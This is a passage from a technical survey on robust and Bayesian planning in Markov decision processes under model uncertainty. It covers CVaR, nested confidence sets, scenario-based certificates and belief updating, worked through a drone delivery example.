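| Men, weighted | 679 | 1,841 | 1,260 |

A worst-case planner would treat women with the Framingham policy. That policy is optimal in the Framingham model, and it gives women fewer QALYs there than in the ACC/AHA model, so the ACC/AHA model doesn't affect the decision. But if the ACC/AHA model is right, the Framingham policy is worse for women than no treatment, probably because it gives many of them drugs whose side effects outweigh a small benefit.

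The weighted policy has the highest average for both sexes, but for women it beats the best ACC/AHA policy by only 3 QALYs per 1,000 patients. Finding out which study is right could be worth more, up to 28 QALYs per 1,000 men and 132 per 1,000 women.

Steimle later compared several objectives on machine maintenance and on a version of the heart disease problem. The policy for the averaged transition function did well on several measures, especially when the models were close to their average. A robust policy whose uncertainty set was rectangular by state and action could choose overly aggressive actions, and could do worse than the policy for the average under every model considered.

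### Adding the worst case to the average

A plain average gives no extra protection against bad models. A planner who wants some can mix it with the worst case, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

V(π) = (1 − w) Σ_P μ(P) R(π, P) + w min over P in U of R(π, P)

This formula also has an interpretation as a worst case over priors. Take a share w of the probability from every model in proportion, and let an adversary move it anywhere in U. The new prior is (1 − w)μ + wη, where η is any distribution over U. The average return under it is

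(1 − w) Σ_P μ(P) R(π, P) + w Σ_P η(P) R(π, P).

The adversary controls only η, and it minimizes the return by putting all of η on the policy's worst model. The second sum then equals the minimum return, which gives V(π). So w is roughly the probability that the prior is useless, for a planner who would assume the worst model in that case.

For the drone, the short route scores 0.9795(1 − w) + 0.30w and the long route scores 0.9278(1 − w) + 0.80w. They tie when 0.0517(1 − w) = 0.50w, so the drone switches to the long route when w exceeds about 0.094. At that weight, the adversary has raised the probability of a storm from 1% to about 10.3%, above which the long route is better on average.

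Hodges and Lehmann's rule sets a minimum for the worst case and then maximises the average, however much that minimum lowers it. In the mixture, w instead determines how much average success the planner will give up to improve the worst case. At w = 0.094, she will give up 0.0517 of average success to raise the worst case by 0.50, but at a smaller w she won't.

The mixture still depends on which models are in U. If the chance of a storm were one in a million, the switch would come at w = 0.103, only slightly later than before, because the second term does not depend on the storm's probability. A planner who trusts the prior to rank bad models needs a penalty that depends on those models' probabilities.

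### Conditional value-at-risk as a limit on reweighting

CVaR supplies such a penalty, because it is equivalent to Van Oosten and Wang's cap on reweighting. An adversary replaces the prior μ with the most damaging ν that gives no model more than 1/f times its prior probability:

CVaR = min over ν of Σ_P ν(P) R(π, P), with Σ_P ν(P) = 1 and 0 ≤ ν(P) ≤ μ(P)/f

To see why, consider how the adversary would choose ν. It raises the worst model to its limit, then the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. By then it has used models whose original probabilities add up to f, and it has multiplied each of them by 1/f. The result is the average over the worst fraction f. (If the last model would take the total above 1, only part of it counts.)

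The earlier formula for CVaR follows from this one. For any number ξ and any ν that the adversary may choose,

Σ ν(P) R(π, P) ≥ ξ − Σ ν(P) max(ξ − R(π, P), 0) ≥ ξ − (1/f) Σ μ(P) max(ξ − R(π, P), 0).

The first step ignores any amount by which returns exceed ξ, and the second uses the limit on ν. So every ξ gives a lower bound on the expected return, whichever ν the adversary chooses. If ξ is the return of the last model the adversary reaches, both steps become equalities, because the adversary gives no weight to better models and raises the weights of all worse ones to their limits. Maximising over ξ therefore gives the CVaR exactly.

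For the drone, the adversary chooses the same weights on both routes, because the storm is worst for both, followed by wind:

| Worst fraction f | Largest factor | Calm | Wind | Storm | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9795 | 0.9278 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9375 | 0.919 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.896 |
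| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

CVaR is thus a robust method whose uncertainty set contains priors instead of transition functions. At f = 1 the set contains only μ, and as f falls it grows until the adversary can put all the weight on the worst model. With a credible region, the adversary can put full weight on any model in the region and none on the models outside it. CVaR excludes no models but limits the weight each can receive, so when f is 5%, a model with a prior of one in a million can get at most 0.002% of the weight. Dividing the storm into several identical kinds makes no difference, because they share the original limit in proportion to their priors.

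The same idea extends to the other coherent risk measures, each of which is a worst case over some set of reweighted priors. Under a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, (1 − w)E[X] + w CVaR, the adversary can't lower any model's probability below 1 − w times its prior or raise it above a cap. If the CVaR covers the worst 5%, the drone switches routes at w of about 0.40, compared with 0.094 when the plain worst case replaces CVaR.

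### Soft-robust algorithms

Soft-robust objectives use a risk measure over the prior to balance average and bad returns. Su and Petrik note that a multi-model MDP is the special case that uses only the average. They add that almost all soft-robust objectives lead to intractable problems, so planners have to choose between slow exact methods and fast approximate ones.

With a finite list of models, the formula with ξ fits into a mixed-integer program. The planner introduces a shortfall yₘ for each model and solves

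maximise ξ − (1/f) Σₘ λₘ yₘ, with yₘ ≥ ξ − R(π, Pₘ) and yₘ ≥ 0.

The solver chooses ξ, the shortfalls and the policy together. The planner can also include the mean by adding it to the objective. Steimle has also adapted branch-and-bound to the worst case, the largest regret and percentile guarantees.

On larger problems, she can alternate between the adversary and the policy:

1. Compute the current policy's return under every model.
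2. Find the adversary's weights by raising the worst models to their limits.
3. Improve the average return under these weights, for example with CADP.
4. Return to the first step, and keep the policy with the best CVaR so far.

Each round is fast, but the policy may never converge. In the earlier example, two valleys each have a 0.8% chance of a storm. Suppose the planner optimizes CVaR over the worst 1%. If all the drones fly through the first valley, the adversary raises the chance of a storm there to 80%, so the planner moves them to the second. The adversary then does the same to the second valley, and the planner moves them back, never reaching the better policy of sending half the drones through each. Changing the policy only slightly in each round avoids these jumps. If the adversary's best weights are unique, changing the policy in the direction that improves the average return under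 those weights also improves the CVaR, so gradient methods can use the weights directly.

*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies reweighting to groups of tasks. Its example is a self-driving car that doesn't know how other drivers will behave. A robust car may treat every driver as aggressive, regardless of what it has observed, and wait for an empty road while traffic builds up behind it. With this method, the car keeps a belief about which group its current task belongs to, and plans for the worst belief among those close to its own. Evidence that a driver is patient therefore makes the car less cautious, but it keeps some protection in case the evidence is misleading.

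### Nested confidence sets

All these methods start from a complete prior, but an expert may be willing to give only a few ranges and her confidence in each. Xu and Mannor (2010) use such statements in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For each state, the planner specifies sets O₁ ⊆ O₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Oₙ of possible transition probabilities and confidence levels c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ = 1, meaning that the true probabilities lie in Oᵢ with probability at least cᵢ. Many priors satisfy these conditions, and the planner maximises the average return under the worst of them.

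This problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Xu and Mannor assume resampled uncertainty and independent transition probabilities across states, so only the average transition probabilities matter. The planner therefore needs only the set of averages that the allowed priors can produce. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) reuses this argument and shows that the set is convex, closed and bounded.

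The worst prior is easy to describe. It must place probability c₁ in the smallest set, and it puts all of this on the worst member. It puts a further c₂ − c₁ on the worst member of the second set, and so on outwards. If the sets are separate for each action, the Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = maxₐ Σᵢ (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) min over p in Oᵢ(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with c₀ = 0.

Suppose an expert is at least 90% sure that a drone completes a leg with probability between 0.90 and 0.97, and certain that the probability is between 0.60 and 1. Robust planning over the outer range uses the worst case, 0.60. The nested method uses the lowest possible average, which is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87. The highest possible average is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.973, so the two ranges have the same effect as a single robust set from 0.87 to 0.973. If a truck could do the same job with probability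 0.80, the robust planner would send the truck, while the nested planner would send the drone.

But the 0.87 guarantee is for an average over transition functions. If the true probability is 0.60, the drone will succeed only 60% of the time, and the expert puts the chance of that case at up to 10%. A planner who cares about that case needs a percentile or CVaR instead of the average.

Independence matters more on a longer route. With ten such legs, the nested method gives a success probability of 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25, and robust planning gives 0.006. If a single cause affects all ten legs, the worst average is 0.9 × 0.90¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.31. So the nested method is somewhat too cautious about the average here, and its result doesn't show that the trip may have a 10% chance of almost certain failure.

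If the inner set contains only the best estimate and has confidence 1 − w, the equation becomes a step-by-step version of the mixture of mean and worst case. This version is easy to solve, but it applies w at every step. With w = 0.094, the worst case has a 63% chance of replacing the estimate at least once in a ten-step trip. To keep that chance at 9.4%, w would have to be about 0.01.

Nested sets work well for beliefs with a single peak, such as a normal distribution, but Yu and Xu find them too restrictive for some other kinds of expert opinion. An expert who thinks that a leg is either very safe or quite dangerous has beliefs with two peaks, and a set that contains both must also contain the unlikely values between them. Yu and Xu allow the sets to be disjoint as well as nested, and let the expert give upper as well as lower limits on the sets' probabilities. The planner can also add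 information about means and variances. With sets of standard shapes, such as polyhedra and ellipsoids, the planner can still solve the problem in polynomial time. In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, this method did better than planning with the estimates, ordinary robust planning and Xu and Mannor's nested sets.

Yu and Xu also consider the case where the prior for a state must be the same at every visit. This case is hard to solve in general, so they suggest solving the easier version, where the prior can change between visits, to get a lower bound on its value. A later variant, *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020), builds the set of priors with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

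### Bayesian risk MDPs

Nested confidence sets stay fixed while the policy runs. Lin, Ren and Zhou, in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2022), object that a plan made this way ignores the data that will arrive later, so the planner may want to change it halfway through. Their alternative makes the posterior part of the state and applies a risk measure at every step. In terms of rewards, the value at step t is

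vₜ(s, μ) = maxₐ ρ_μ( Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + vₜ₊₁(s′, μ′)] ).

Here ρ_μ is a risk measure, such as CVaR, over the transition functions P under the current belief μ, and μ′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the move to s′. The planner can work out in advance how the policy will respond to every possible set of observations. She chooses each step assuming that she will act on the same equation later, so she never has a reason to abandon the plan. Online versions collect data and replan as they go.

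This takes a lot of computation because the state now includes a distribution. Lin and colleagues use priors whose posteriors can be described by a few numbers, such as the Dirichlet. They then represent the value function as a list of simpler functions, a technique from problems in which the planner cannot see the true state. The list still grows very quickly. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, it has 2 functions at the last decision, then 8, 128 and 32,768 as the calculation works back through the three decisions before it. Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation for CVaR that keeps only one function per action at every step.

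Applying CVaR repeatedly can also bring back the excess caution that the prior was supposed to remove. Lin and colleagues, who minimise costs, compare their method with one that applies CVaR only at the start and averages afterwards. They conclude that the one-off version gives the higher cost, but their argument supports the opposite, because the CVaR of a cost is an average over the worst outcomes and so is never below the mean.

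The two-leg flight in an unchanging wind shows the problem. Either wind gives a success probability of 0.792, so the CVaR of the whole trip is 0.792 for every f. If the two winds are equally likely and the drone observes only whether it has arrived, the chance of a headwind on the way home is still 55% after a safe arrival at the village. CVaR over the worst half of cases, or any smaller fraction, therefore assumes a headwind for the flight home. At the depot it assumes a headwind for the flight out as well, and the value falls to 0.64, as it did with a rectangular set. As with k-rectangular sets, the method gives the correct 0.792 if the drone can measure the wind on the way out.

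Updating the beliefs can have the opposite effect when the same model is bad at every step. Suppose ten legs share the same weather. It is good with probability 0.95, in which case each leg succeeds with probability 0.99, and otherwise each leg succeeds with probability 0.80. Over the worst 20% of cases, the values for the trip are:

| Measure | Success probability |
|---|---|
| CVaR of the whole trip | 0.71 |
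| CVaR at every leg, beliefs never updated | 0.55 |
| CVaR at every leg, beliefs updated after each leg | 0.72 |

Without updating, the adversary raises the chance of bad weather from 5% to 25% on every leg. With updating, each safe leg lowers the planner's belief in bad weather. By the tenth leg that belief is 0.8%, which the adversary can raise to only 4%. The adversary starts each leg from the planner's belief, so its earlier reweighting doesn't carry over. It can therefore switch models between steps, which made the wind example too cautious, but it can't accumulate weight on one bad model over many steps. As a result, the value of a Bayesian risk MDP can be lower or higher than the CVaR of the policy's return.

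## Working from sampled models alone

Bayesian risk MDPs, like most of the methods before them, start from a prior that the planner can write down, but sometimes she has only examples. A drone operator may have weather records for several hundred days but no formula for how wind, gusts and visibility vary together. Or she may have recordings of expert pilots on many days, which show how a drone moved in each day's weather. Each day corresponds to one transition function, called an environment below. The problem is an uncertain parametric MDP, and the days are samples from its distribution over environments, which she doesn't know.

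The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, applies when only sampled models are available. It treats past environments as a random sample of future ones, and bounds the probability that the next one will be worse than all of them.

### Seen and hidden parameters

The drone can do better if the operator knows the day's weather before she chooses a policy. Suppose, in an invented example, that the wind blows from the north on half the days and from the south on the rest. One route succeeds with probability 0.95 in a north wind and 0.30 in a south wind, and another route does the reverse. If the operator checks the wind each morning, she can choose the route that succeeds with probability 0.95 that day. If she must load the same policy every day, a fixed route succeeds with probability 0.95 on half the days and 0.30 on the other half, while a policy that picks either route with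 equal probability succeeds with probability 0.625 every day.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the operator checks the environment before choosing a policy, so the policy may differ from day to day. It fixes a requirement, such as a 90% chance of arrival, and bounds the share of environments in which some policy meets it. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) looks for a single policy to use when the operator can't check, and bounds the probability that it falls short in a new environment.

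Results for seen parameters are an upper bound for any fixed policy, because no policy can beat the best one for the environment it is in. The gap between this bound and a fixed policy's result shows how much a wind sensor would help. In the earlier example with calm, wind and storm, an operator who sees the weather takes the long route only in storms, which raises the average success rate from 0.9795 to 0.9845 and saves about five parcels in 1,000. A drone that works out the weather during the flight would have a success rate somewhere between these two.

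### The scenario bound

A planner tests one fixed policy in N fresh environments, drawn independently from the distribution that future ones will come from. She then promises the lowest return she saw, m. The violation risk is the probability that the policy's return X in a new environment is below m.

To bound the probability that this risk exceeds some level e, let q be the e-quantile of X. This means that X is below q with probability at most e, and at or below q with probability at least e. The planner doesn't need to know q:

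1. If m is at or below q, then X falls below m with probability at most e, so the promise is good enough.
2. The risk can therefore exceed e only if m is above q, which requires all N results to be above q.
3. Each result is above q with probability at most 1 − e, and the results are independent. So this happens with probability at most (1 − e)ᴺ.

For a risk of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the planner needs 0.99ᴺ to be at most 0.01, so it must sample at least N = 459 environments. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this number only to 688, but lowering the risk to 0.1% at 99% confidence increases it to 4,603.

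The number of states, actions and parameters doesn't appear in the bound. The bound covers only the return of one policy, unlike the distribution-free sets described earlier, which must cover the whole transition function. Evaluating the policy in each environment still takes longer for larger models.

In such a guarantee, the 1% is the chance that the guarantee fails in a new environment, and the 99% is the chance that the planner's sample was good enough to support this claim. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that this risk of failure is unacceptable in some safety-critical applications. It describes an alternative that uses a known limit on how fast the result can change with the parameters. If the operator knew that a one-knot change in wind speed never changes the success rate by more than 0.01, tests at closely spaced wind speeds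 would bound the success rate at all the speeds in between. But with many parameters, such a grid needs far too many tests.

On average, the risk is much lower than the bound. The next result is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 results, so the probability that it is the lowest is about 1/(N + 1), or 0.2% when N is 459.

The samples must also be independent, which weather records often aren't. Storms come in spells, so 459 consecutive days contain less information than 459 days spread over many years. Separately, if the climate has changed since the records began, the samples come from the wrong distribution.

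### Discarding the worst samples

One freak storm among the samples can pull the promise down a long way. The planner can choose in advance to discard the k lowest results and promise the next one. The risk then exceeds e only if at most k of the N results are at or below q, which happens with probability at most

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. With k = 0 this is the earlier bound. For 1% risk and 99% confidence, the planner needs 662 environments to discard one result and 838 to discard two. With a fixed number of environments, discarding gives a higher promise with a higher risk.

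She can also fix the promised return in advance, count how many environments fall short of it, and apply the same formula with k as the number of failures. For example, the drone's operator may want to show that the short route succeeds with probability at least 0.95. She has records of 1,000 independent days, ten of them stormy. At 99% confidence, these records give an upper bound of about 2% on the violation risk, although storms come on only 1% of days. The forecaster's prior gives the 1% directly, but the operator then has to trust the forecaster.

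Badings and colleagues use a more cautious version for fixed requirements, dividing the permitted error by N. If two of ten samples fail, their version gives 90% confidence that at least 38.8% of environments meet the requirement. Without the division, the figure is 55%. The division would protect a planner who sets the requirement after seeing the results, but it is unnecessary if the planner sets the requirement beforehand.

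In their main test, a drone crosses a valley with obstacles, in a model with about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters. The drone needed a 90% chance of arriving safely. They drew 5,000 samples of the weather, and the whole calculation took about ten minutes. When all kinds of weather were equally likely, a policy that met this requirement existed on at least 90.6% of days. Applying the same bound to the failures gave an upper limit of 94.6%. Each bound holds with 99.99% confidence. When winds towards the north or the west were twice as likely as others, the lower bound fell to about 77%. The weather came from these assumed distributions, not real records, so the test shows that the method is practical but gives little evidence about real valleys.

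### Why the test samples must be fresh

The scenario bound assumes that the planner fixed the policy before testing it on the sampled environments. If the planner also uses those environments to choose the policy, the test results are no longer a fair sample of the policy's returns.

Suppose an operator has 90 days of records for 1,000 possible routes, and each route is impassable on 6% of days, independently of the others. If she had chosen one route in advance and it was passable on all 90 days, she could conclude with 99% confidence that its risk of being impassable is at most 5%, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. But each route has a 0.4% chance of a perfect record, so about four of the 1,000 will have one by luck. If she searches all the routes for a perfect record, she has a 98% chance of finding one. That route's true risk is still 6%, so the 5% bound is false.

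She could make the bound hold for every stationary deterministic policy at once by dividing the permitted error among them. With 100 states and four actions, this raises the number of environments needed for 1% risk and 99% confidence from 459 to about 14,300. Setting some environments aside for testing usually requires far fewer. Badings and colleagues don't need to do this, because the best return in one environment doesn't depend on the other samples.

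Rickard and colleagues certify a policy on its own training samples by counting the support samples, which are those whose removal would change the policy. If only a few samples determine the policy, the rest work much like a test set. They then use a theorem from scenario optimisation to convert the number of support samples into a bound on the violation risk. More support samples give a worse bound.

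To find the policy, Rickard and colleagues start with random actions and repeat two steps. They find the sampled environment in which the current policy does worst, then adjust the action probabilities to improve the return there. The support samples are the environments that tie for worst at the end. Counting them this way is valid only if the method has found a unique optimum and the support samples alone would lead to the same policy. Rickard and colleagues assume both conditions, support convergence with experiments, and leave a full analysis to later work. A certificate from fresh samples needs none of these assumptions.

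Their experiments also show what happens when a planner relies on a guarantee for seen parameters without being able to see them. They used the drone benchmark with 200 sampled environments and a confidence of 99.999%. The promises in the table are success probabilities, and the failure rates are the shares of new environments in which the drone did worse than promised:

| Weather | Promise, parameters seen | Failures if seen | Failures if hidden | Promise, one policy | Risk bound | Failures |
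|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All winds equally likely | 0.301 | 0.3% | 75% | 0.195 | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| More wind to the west | 0.198 | 0.2% | 80% | 0.102 | 44.0% | 7.1% |
| More wind to the north | 0.564 | 0.3% | 76% | 0.444 | 16.3% | 10.1% |

The "hidden" column shows results from flying the best policy for one day's weather in another day's weather. These policies fell short of their guaranteed performance on at least three quarters of days, although the method's bound on such failures was 5.6% for seen parameters. The single policy has a lower guarantee but meets it on about nine days in ten. It took about 24 hours to compute in the first case, compared with 16 minutes for the method with seen parameters.

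### Environments known only from trajectories

So far, the planner has known each sampled environment's transition function exactly. In practice, she may only have watched the drone fly in it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the scenario bound to this case:

1. Split the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
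2. Learn a policy from the training set, by any method.
3. In each verification environment, use recorded trajectories to put a confidence interval around every transition probability. Choose the widths so that all the intervals in that environment hold together with probability at least 1 − γ.
4. Compute the policy's worst-case return within the intervals. With probability at least 1 − γ, this is a lower bound on its true return in that environment.
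5. Promise the smallest of these lower bounds.

The guarantee can now fail because the sampled environments were unusually favorable or because some of the lower bounds are wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues set γ to 0.0001 and use 300 verification environments. The probability that all 300 lower bounds hold is then only about 97%, too low for an overall confidence of 99%.

They get round this by letting a few bounds be wrong. Suppose at least K of the N bounds hold. The promise is then no higher than the lowest true return among those K environments. In the worst case, the other N − K environments have the lowest true returns of all, so the risk is at most what it would be if the planner had discarded the worst N − K samples. The risk bound e solves

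Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ⁻ᴷ C(N, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = Pr(at least K bounds hold) − (1 − η),

where η is the permitted chance that the whole guarantee is false. At least 299 of the 300 bounds hold with probability 99.96%, which leaves almost all of the permitted 1% for the sampling of environments. If the planner knew the true returns, the risk bound would be 0.015. By this formula, allowing one wrong bound raises it to 0.022, and allowing two raises it to just under 0.028. Schnitzer and colleagues report 0.027.

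The experiments tested the method on six standard problems. Each had 600 sampled environments, half for training and half for verification, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. One problem used only 150 environments for verification. In the drone problem, the guaranteed success probability was 0.7100, and the policy's lowest true success probability in the verification environments was 0.7110, so estimating the environments from trajectories lowered the guarantee very little. In all six problems, the guarantee was within about 1.1% of the true worst value.

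The drone performed worse than the guaranteed level in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments, far below the bound of 2.7%. This is about the expected rate, since a new result has, on average, a 1/301 chance of falling below the lowest of 300 sampled results. The bound is higher because it has to hold for 99% of possible sets of 300 samples.

Discarding samples works as before, with the same allowance for wrong bounds. The drone's results were:

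| Samples discarded | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

Each row's bound holds with 99% confidence on its own. A planner who wants to see all three bounds before choosing one should divide the allowed 1% chance of error among them.

The main weakness is the amount of data required. A million trajectories in each of 300 environments is 300 million flights, and the weather would have to stay the same for a million flights at a time. That is possible in a simulator but not over a real valley.

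### Merging samples into one interval model

The planner also needs a way to learn a policy from the training environments. A simple method gives each transition an interval from its lowest to its highest probability in those environments, then solves the resulting robust MDP quickly with robust value iteration. But the intervals don't record which probabilities occurred together, so the rectangular adversary can combine the worst parts of different environments.

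In the two-leg flight in an unchanging wind, merging one day of each wind into intervals brings back the overcautious worst case of 0.64 instead of 0.792. More samples can't help, because extra days can only widen the intervals. Rickard and colleagues give a similar reason for the drone benchmark, where the wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. With merged intervals, the guarantees fell to 0.065, 0.012 and 0.050, compared with 0.195, 0.102 and 0.444 for their own policy. The certificate for the merged model was also worthless, with a risk bound of 100%, because every sample that sets the end of an interval counts as a support sample.

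Schnitzer and colleagues merge environments only for training. They keep the verification environments separate, so a cautious policy may lower the guarantee but can't make it false. They compared merged intervals with robust meta reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in many environments and concentrates on the worst ones. Merged intervals gave the better policy in five of the six problems. For the drone, the lowest true success probability was 0.711 with merged intervals and 0.671 with meta reinforcement learning. For a remotely controlled vehicle, the corresponding figures were 0.785 and 0.0002.

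The exception was a problem in which the planner must advance six times in a row. One action advances with an unknown probability p and otherwise returns to the start, and the other advances with probability 1 − p. At least one action always advances with probability ½ or more, but the merged intervals allow both probabilities to be low at once. The interval method also can't produce policies that randomise, and choosing between the actions with a fair coin would advance with probability ½ whatever p is, taking 126 steps on average. The interval method's policy took 485 steps on average in its worst environment, while the policy from trial and error took 127. Merged intervals can therefore be a good way to train a policy, but they do badly when the same unknown affects different actions in opposite ways.

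Other methods keep the environments separate during training. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) searches for a single policy that reaches a required value in every environment of a given family. Applying this to a training set would avoid impossible combinations, but the planner would still need fresh samples for the certificate. If she has narrowed the choice to two policies, *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) offers a way to approximate the difference between their results as a function of the parameters. It also tests which policy is better on average over the whole parameter space, with equal weight on every parameter value. This average suits a planner who knows the range of the parameters but not which values are likelier.

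### Certificates without a model

Confidence intervals for every transition bound one policy's return only indirectly. The permitted error γ has to cover all the unknown transitions, so the intervals widen as the model grows, and a rectangular adversary then combines the worst ends of those intervals. One remedy is to constrain the intervals in each environment using the parameters they share, as Schnitzer and colleagues do for a single unknown MDP in their work on the Mars rover.

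*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the intervals with repeated runs of the finished policy in each sampled environment. These runs give a lower confidence bound on the policy's average return in that environment. For example, if 1,000 flights in one environment all succeed, the success probability is at least 0.991 with 99.99% confidence. The planner fixes a required return in advance and counts the environments whose lower bound is below it. A formula much like the one above then bounds the violation risk.

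In a grid world where an agent must cross one of two slippery bridges, this gave tighter guarantees than the 2024 method from the same number of environments and runs. On a larger grid, the older method's guarantees became much looser, while the new method's guarantees stayed about as close to the measured results as before. The new method also works when the states are continuous and no list of transitions exists. Schnitzer and colleagues tested it on simulated running robots whose mass and size varied between environments.

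Their formula is still more cautious than necessary when the requirement is fixed, because it divides the permitted error by N + 1. With 200 environments and their settings, the lowest risk it can certify is about 7%, even if every environment passes. A simpler argument gives about 2.3%. If all 200 pass, the basic scenario bound limits the share of environments that would fail the test to 1 − 0.01^(1/200) at 99% confidence. An environment that falls short of the requirement passes the test with probability at most 0.0001, so the share that falls short can be only slightly higher than the share that would fail.

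A planner who certifies a policy by testing it directly needs runs of that policy, so she cannot use old recordings of expert pilots unless the policy flies exactly as they did. Interval models can use trajectories from any policy. But where the experts never tried an action, the intervals are almost as wide as they can be, and a policy that relies on that action gets a weak guarantee.

All these certificates concern the policy's average result within an environment. An operator with a single parcel to send can instead make one test flight in each of N environments and apply the scenario bound to the outcomes. If 459 such flights all arrive, the chance of losing the next parcel is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. This method needs no intervals and adds no second source of error. Extra flights in the same environment don't count as new samples, because they share the same weather.

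## Updating the beliefs while the policy runs

A scenario certificate uses data that the planner collects before running the policy. Once the policy is running, every transition is another observation. Under static uncertainty, these observations gradually reveal the true transition function, so the planner can start cautiously and relax as evidence comes in, or become more cautious if the evidence warrants it.

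### A gust before take-off

Suppose a sensor at the drone's depot checks for gusts during the ten minutes before take-off, and records one. Multiplying the prior by the probability of a gust in each kind of weather gives:

| Weather | Prior | Probability of a gust | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.625 |
| Wind | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.3125 |
| Storm | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0625 |

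The products add up to 0.144, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior.

The storm now has a probability of 6.25%, so a 99% guarantee has to cover it. The guarantee drops from 0.95 to 0.30 for the short route and from 0.92 to 0.80 for the long one, so the planner switches to the long route. But the short route still has the higher mean return, 0.934 against 0.919, so a planner that maximises the average return would stay on it despite the gust.

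The next reading can reverse the decision, assuming that readings are independent given the weather. After ten minutes without a gust, the storm's probability falls to 0.9% and the short route again has the better 99% guarantee. After a second gust, the storm's probability rises to 20%, and the long route is then better on average too, by 0.898 to 0.826.

### Beliefs as part of the state

A planner who knows that more readings are coming can take them into account from the start. A Bayes-adaptive MDP does this by adding the current beliefs to the state. If μ(P) is the current probability of transition function P, the Bellman equation becomes

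v(s, μ) = maxₐ Σ_P μ(P) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′, μ′)],

where μ′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the move to s′. A Bayesian risk MDP has the same structure, with a risk measure in place of the average over P. An action can now be valuable because of what it reveals as well as what it earns, and the solution is the policy with the highest mean return under static uncertainty.

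Suppose the drone's operator can delay take-off for at most two readings and wants to maximise the mean success rate. The short route is better whatever a single reading shows, so a planner who looked only one reading ahead would never take one. But two gusts in a row, which have a probability of 4%, would make her switch to the long route. Her best plan is to take one reading, take another only if the first shows a gust, and fly the long route only if both do. This raises the average success rate from 0.9795 to 0.9823, which saves almost three parcels in 1,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay for each reading is less harmful than losing about 0.0025 of a parcel.

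The drawback is that the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. With two actions and five possible next states, each step can turn out in ten ways, so there are ten billion possible histories after ten steps. Histories with the same transition counts lead to the same Dirichlet posterior, so there are fewer beliefs than histories, but their number still grows too fast for exact planning in all but small problems. Steimle's exact method, which solves the same kind of problem for a finite list of models, was already slow with two states and two actions. The Bayes-adaptive MDP also maximises only the mean, so it offers no special protection against bad transition functions.

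### Updating, rebuilding and solving again

Most methods use a cheaper cycle:

1. Follow the current policy for a while and record the transitions.
2. Update the posterior, or whatever represents the beliefs.
3. Rebuild the uncertainty set.
4. Solve the robust MDP over the new set, and return to the first step.

Each pass takes no more computation than the methods for fixed data. But the planner computes each policy as if its uncertainty set were final, so she never chooses an action in order to learn from it. The error probability also applies to each set separately. If she rebuilds a 99% credible region 100 times, the chance that at least one of the regions excludes the true transition function can be well above 1%.

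Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, designed a version of this cycle for data that may contradict the prior. Each transition has an interval for its probability and a second interval for the prior's strength, which gives the smallest and largest number of observations the prior is worth. If the observed frequencies at a state-action pair respect all the lower bounds there, the new lower bound for next state i is

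(n̄ · lᵢ + kᵢ) / (n̄ + N),

where lᵢ is the old bound, kᵢ the number of moves to that state, N the total number of observations and n̄ the larger strength. If any frequency is below its lower bound, the rule uses the smaller strength instead, so the data count for more. Upper bounds work the same way.

Suppose an expert estimates that a drone completes a leg with probability between 0.80 and 0.90, and gives her estimates the weight of 10 to 100 flights. She puts the probability of turning back between 0.05 and 0.20, and of landing elsewhere between 0.02 and 0.15. If 17 of 20 flights arrive, two turn back and one lands elsewhere, all three frequencies fall within her intervals, and the interval for arrival narrows to 0.81–0.89. If only 14 arrive, four turn back and two land elsewhere, the arrival frequency of 0.70 conflicts with her lower bound, and the interval moves down and widens to 0.73–0.87.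 A Dirichlet posterior would usually narrow here too. A conflict doesn't always widen the interval, though. If there are only two next states and their intervals mirror each other, a conflict makes the rule use the smaller weight for both bounds, so the interval moves further but still narrows.

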